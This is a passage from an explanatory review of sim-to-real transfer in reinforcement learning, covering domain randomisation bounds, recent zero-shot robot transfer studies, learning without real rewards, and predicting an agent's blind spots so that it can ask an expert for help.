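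For an infinite set of simulators, the bound is divided by the probability of drawing one close to reality. If a close simulator had to have all 95 of the arm's quantities in the correct half of their ranges, one would turn up about once in 4 × 10²⁸ draws. The true odds may be much better, because quantities that hardly affect the policy's value don't have to match. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds require, at a minimum, a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

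All these bounds assume that the set contains the real environment or something close to it. Widening the ranges makes this more likely, but the bound for a finite set rises with the number of simulators. Engineers who have recordings of the real robot can avoid this trade-off by fitting the randomisation to those recordings before training, a method that Fickinger and colleagues analyse.

### Zero-shot transfer in 2025 and 2026

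Zero-shot transfer to real robots is now common, and recent experiments mostly test what to vary in simulation and by how much. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran more than 10,000 real trials with vision-language-action models trained only in simulation. Varying table height and camera position improved transfer more than varying background textures or lighting. More realistic images and physics also helped, but with diminishing returns.

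Jin and colleagues got better results when they redrew the varied factors at every frame than when they kept them the same for an episode. This is compatible with the idea that a policy should identify its environment, because the two approaches suit different quantities. Changing the wallpaper at every frame trains the policy to ignore it, which is useful because wallpaper doesn't affect what the robot should do. Friction does, so it is worth keeping constant long enough for the policy to identify it.

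*AffordSim* (2026) tests how wide the ranges should be, on the task of putting a banana on a plate. In the real tests, object positions varied within a 10-centimetre window. The π0.5 model succeeded in 10% of trials after training with fixed positions, 30% after training with a 10-centimetre window, 50% with 20 and 40% with 30. Each setting had only ten trials, so the difference between 50% and 40% is a single trial, and the wider windows also came with more demonstrations. Still, a ninefold increase in demonstrations between the 10- and 30-centimetre windows raised the success rate only from 30% to 40%.

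*Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes how training uses the randomisation ranges instead of widening them. Ordinary randomisation shows the policy one version of the object per episode. This method simulates a set of versions at the same time, so the policy learns to choose actions that suit several possible outcomes. Ten versions per set were enough for a robot to learn a difficult catching task in simulation and do it reliably in reality.

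Transfer to humanoid robots that walk and handle objects now works without real-world practice too, though not always reliably. In *HuGo* (2026), language models write the program that directs a Unitree G1 humanoid. For each of two tasks, the team ran 15 real trials of each of the three programs that succeeded most often in simulation. The best program succeeded in 93.3% of trials on one task and 66.7% on the other, close to its simulated rate. Some of the others did worse than in simulation, mainly because of differences in contact and in how well the robot followed small movement commands. Only the real trials showed which program would transfer best, so the best program's results somewhat overstate what a designer could expect without such trials.

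*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with 45 demonstrations, which people gave by steering a simulated G1. Software adapted these to new layouts and kept the attempts that succeeded in simulation, which produced 4,800 demonstrations. A model trained only on simulated data completed three long tasks on the real robot in 66.7% of trials on average, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations. Across five kinds of changed conditions, the method raised success from 23% to 69% without further real demonstrations. The robot needed no practice in the test environment, but the researchers had built the simulated rooms and objects from smartphone pictures of the real ones.

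### Real observations without real rewards

A learner can also gather information about a new environment without anyone scoring its attempts there. Zhong, Deshmukh and Scott (2019), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning without Real-World Feedback*, study a learner that receives rewards in its simulators but none in the real environment. It still runs episodes in the real environment, choosing the actions and recording its observations.

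Their assumption about how the environments relate is almost the opposite of Jiang's. Every environment has the same hidden states and the same deterministic transitions. The environments differ in how each state looks and how much reward each action brings.

Suppose a robot waters plants in greenhouses that all have the same layout. The plant varieties differ in leaf colour and in how much water suits them. The robot trains in many simulated greenhouses and learns how much water suits plants of each leaf colour. In a real greenhouse, it first drives along the rows and photographs the leaves. It can then choose suitable amounts without having been told whether any plant there has thrived.

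The general method has three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of observations in every state of every simulator.
2. Use the simulated rewards to learn a predictor of future reward. Its inputs are the environment's observation distributions, the current observation and an action.
3. Visit the same states in the real environment, estimate the observation distributions there, and give them to the predictor.

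The guarantee requires a good deal of the simulators and of the real environment:

- The simulators and the real environment are independent draws from the same distribution of environments.
- An environment's observation distributions determine its rewards, and a small change in appearance changes the predictions only slightly.
- The learner starts with a finite list of candidate predictors that includes a correct one.
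- Different states of one environment have distinguishable observation distributions.
- The current observation is enough to choose the best action.
- The observation distributions are smooth.

The number of real episodes is at most about

(H²√A/ε)^(2 + d/α),

up to constants and logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions, d is how many numbers make up an observation, and α measures smoothness. For a horizon of 10, four actions and a permitted loss of 0.1, this is about 4 million episodes if the distributions are perfectly smooth and 8 billion if α equals d. With 100 states at each step, the best bounds that Zhong and colleagues cite for learning from scratch, with rewards, come to about 400 billion. For camera images, the advantage would require extraordinary smoothness. An image of 64 by 64 colour pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, so α would have to be in the thousands.

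The learner also needs about H⁴A/ε² simulators, again around 4 million in this example. The guarantee holds on average over possible real environments, so if total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the permitted loss is 0.1, the learner could still earn nothing in one real environment out of ten.

The method also does not avoid dangerous trials. The robot must collect observations in all the states it found in simulation, including states that a good policy would never enter. The method saves the labour of scoring, which the Jaco arm's trials needed, but a hospital could use neither this method nor Jiang's repair algorithm.

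### A feature missing from every simulator

Peng and colleagues had not trained their arm with the packet of crisps, but the packet acted like a change in friction, which they had varied in training. Other test conditions don't resemble anything in training. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, the edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole in the robot hand, which their simulator left out. When they replaced the block with a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not varied anything related to rolling during training.

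In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) consider a harder case, in which the agent doesn't notice the surprise. Suppose a driving simulator contains no emergency vehicles, and the agent's description of the road has no way to represent them. In the real world, an approaching ambulance then looks like any other vehicle, so the agent keeps driving with full confidence when it should pull over.

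More randomisation wouldn't help, because the simulator has no ambulances to vary. Retraining on real roads wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent still couldn't tell apart two situations that require different actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore leave the policy unchanged and try to predict where it will fail, so that the agent can ask for help. They call a state a blind spot if the agent's usual action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

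The predictions come from an expert who can see what the agent can't:

1. The expert acts in the real environment or judges the agent's actions there. Each judgement becomes a label, acceptable or unacceptable, attached to the state as the agent sees it.
2. One state can collect contradictory labels, because it stands for several real situations. A statistical method estimates how reliable the labels are and which states are truly blind spots, alternating between the two until the estimates settle.
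3. A classifier learns to predict the probability of a blind spot in states without labels. Blind spots are rare, so the method repeats those examples in training and then adjusts the warning threshold to match their true frequency.
4. In use, the agent asks the expert what to do whenever the probability exceeds the threshold.

If the expert judges the agent's action directly, one "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of "acceptable" labels proves that it is safe. For example, if one in 100 vehicles that look alike to the agent is an ambulance, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 50 is an ambulance and all 50 labels are "acceptable".

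The classifier also needs a clue that the agent can observe. An agent that doesn't recognise ambulances may still register that a vehicle is large and white. Without such a clue, the map can only mark either every vehicle or none as a possible blind spot.

### Tests of the error map

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, using a program as the expert. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The test version also contains bad fruit, which the agent should avoid but can't distinguish from good fruit. A strict expert accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to the worst mistakes.

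They compared several kinds of feedback. In a demonstration, the expert plays, and the agent marks every state where it would have acted differently. With review, the expert then says which of these differences would have been real mistakes. With corrections, the agent plays and the expert interrupts it. For comparison, the expert also judges the agent's actions in randomly chosen states, which a person could hardly do in practice. The table gives F1 scores for states without labels. F1 combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of blind spots found, and a perfect score is 1.

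| Feedback | Strict expert | Lenient expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Demonstrations | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Demonstrations did badly with the lenient expert because a good player moves away from bad fruit early, so the agent never gets labels for the states close to bad fruit, where its own policy takes it. Corrections supply those labels because they are given in the states the agent reaches.

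The second test measured whether the maps prevent mistakes. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through gaps between pipes. In the test version, some pipes are copper, but the agent can't tell which, and flying high near them carries a large penalty.

| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward, strict expert | Time spent asking | Reward, lenient expert | Time spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
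| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
| Map from corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |

With the lenient expert, the agent using the map from corrections asked only 14% of the time and recovered 58% of the reward lost by never asking. The map from reviewed demonstrations was worse than no map. The expert had judged the agent's first moves harmless, so the agent didn't ask and went on to fly high past the copper pipes.

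Even with the best map, the agent earned far less reward than it did by always asking, partly because the threshold treated a missed blind spot as no worse than an unnecessary question. For a car, a designer would choose a lower threshold and accept more unnecessary questions. The games also have only a handful of state variables each, so they are little help in estimating how many labels a driving agent with cameras would need.

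All the labels come from the test environment, because an agent can't learn from simulation that ignoring an ambulance is a mistake if no simulator contains one. A designer who thought of ambulances in advance could add them to the simulator, so the remaining blind spots are those nobody thought of. Worst-case training has the same limit, because the designer has to describe the perturbation set.

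The amount of access needed depends on the kind of feedback. Unreviewed demonstrations could come from existing recordings of human drivers, if the recordings include what the agent would have observed. Corrections produced the better maps in Flappy Bird, but they require the agent to drive on real roads while someone watches, ready to take over.
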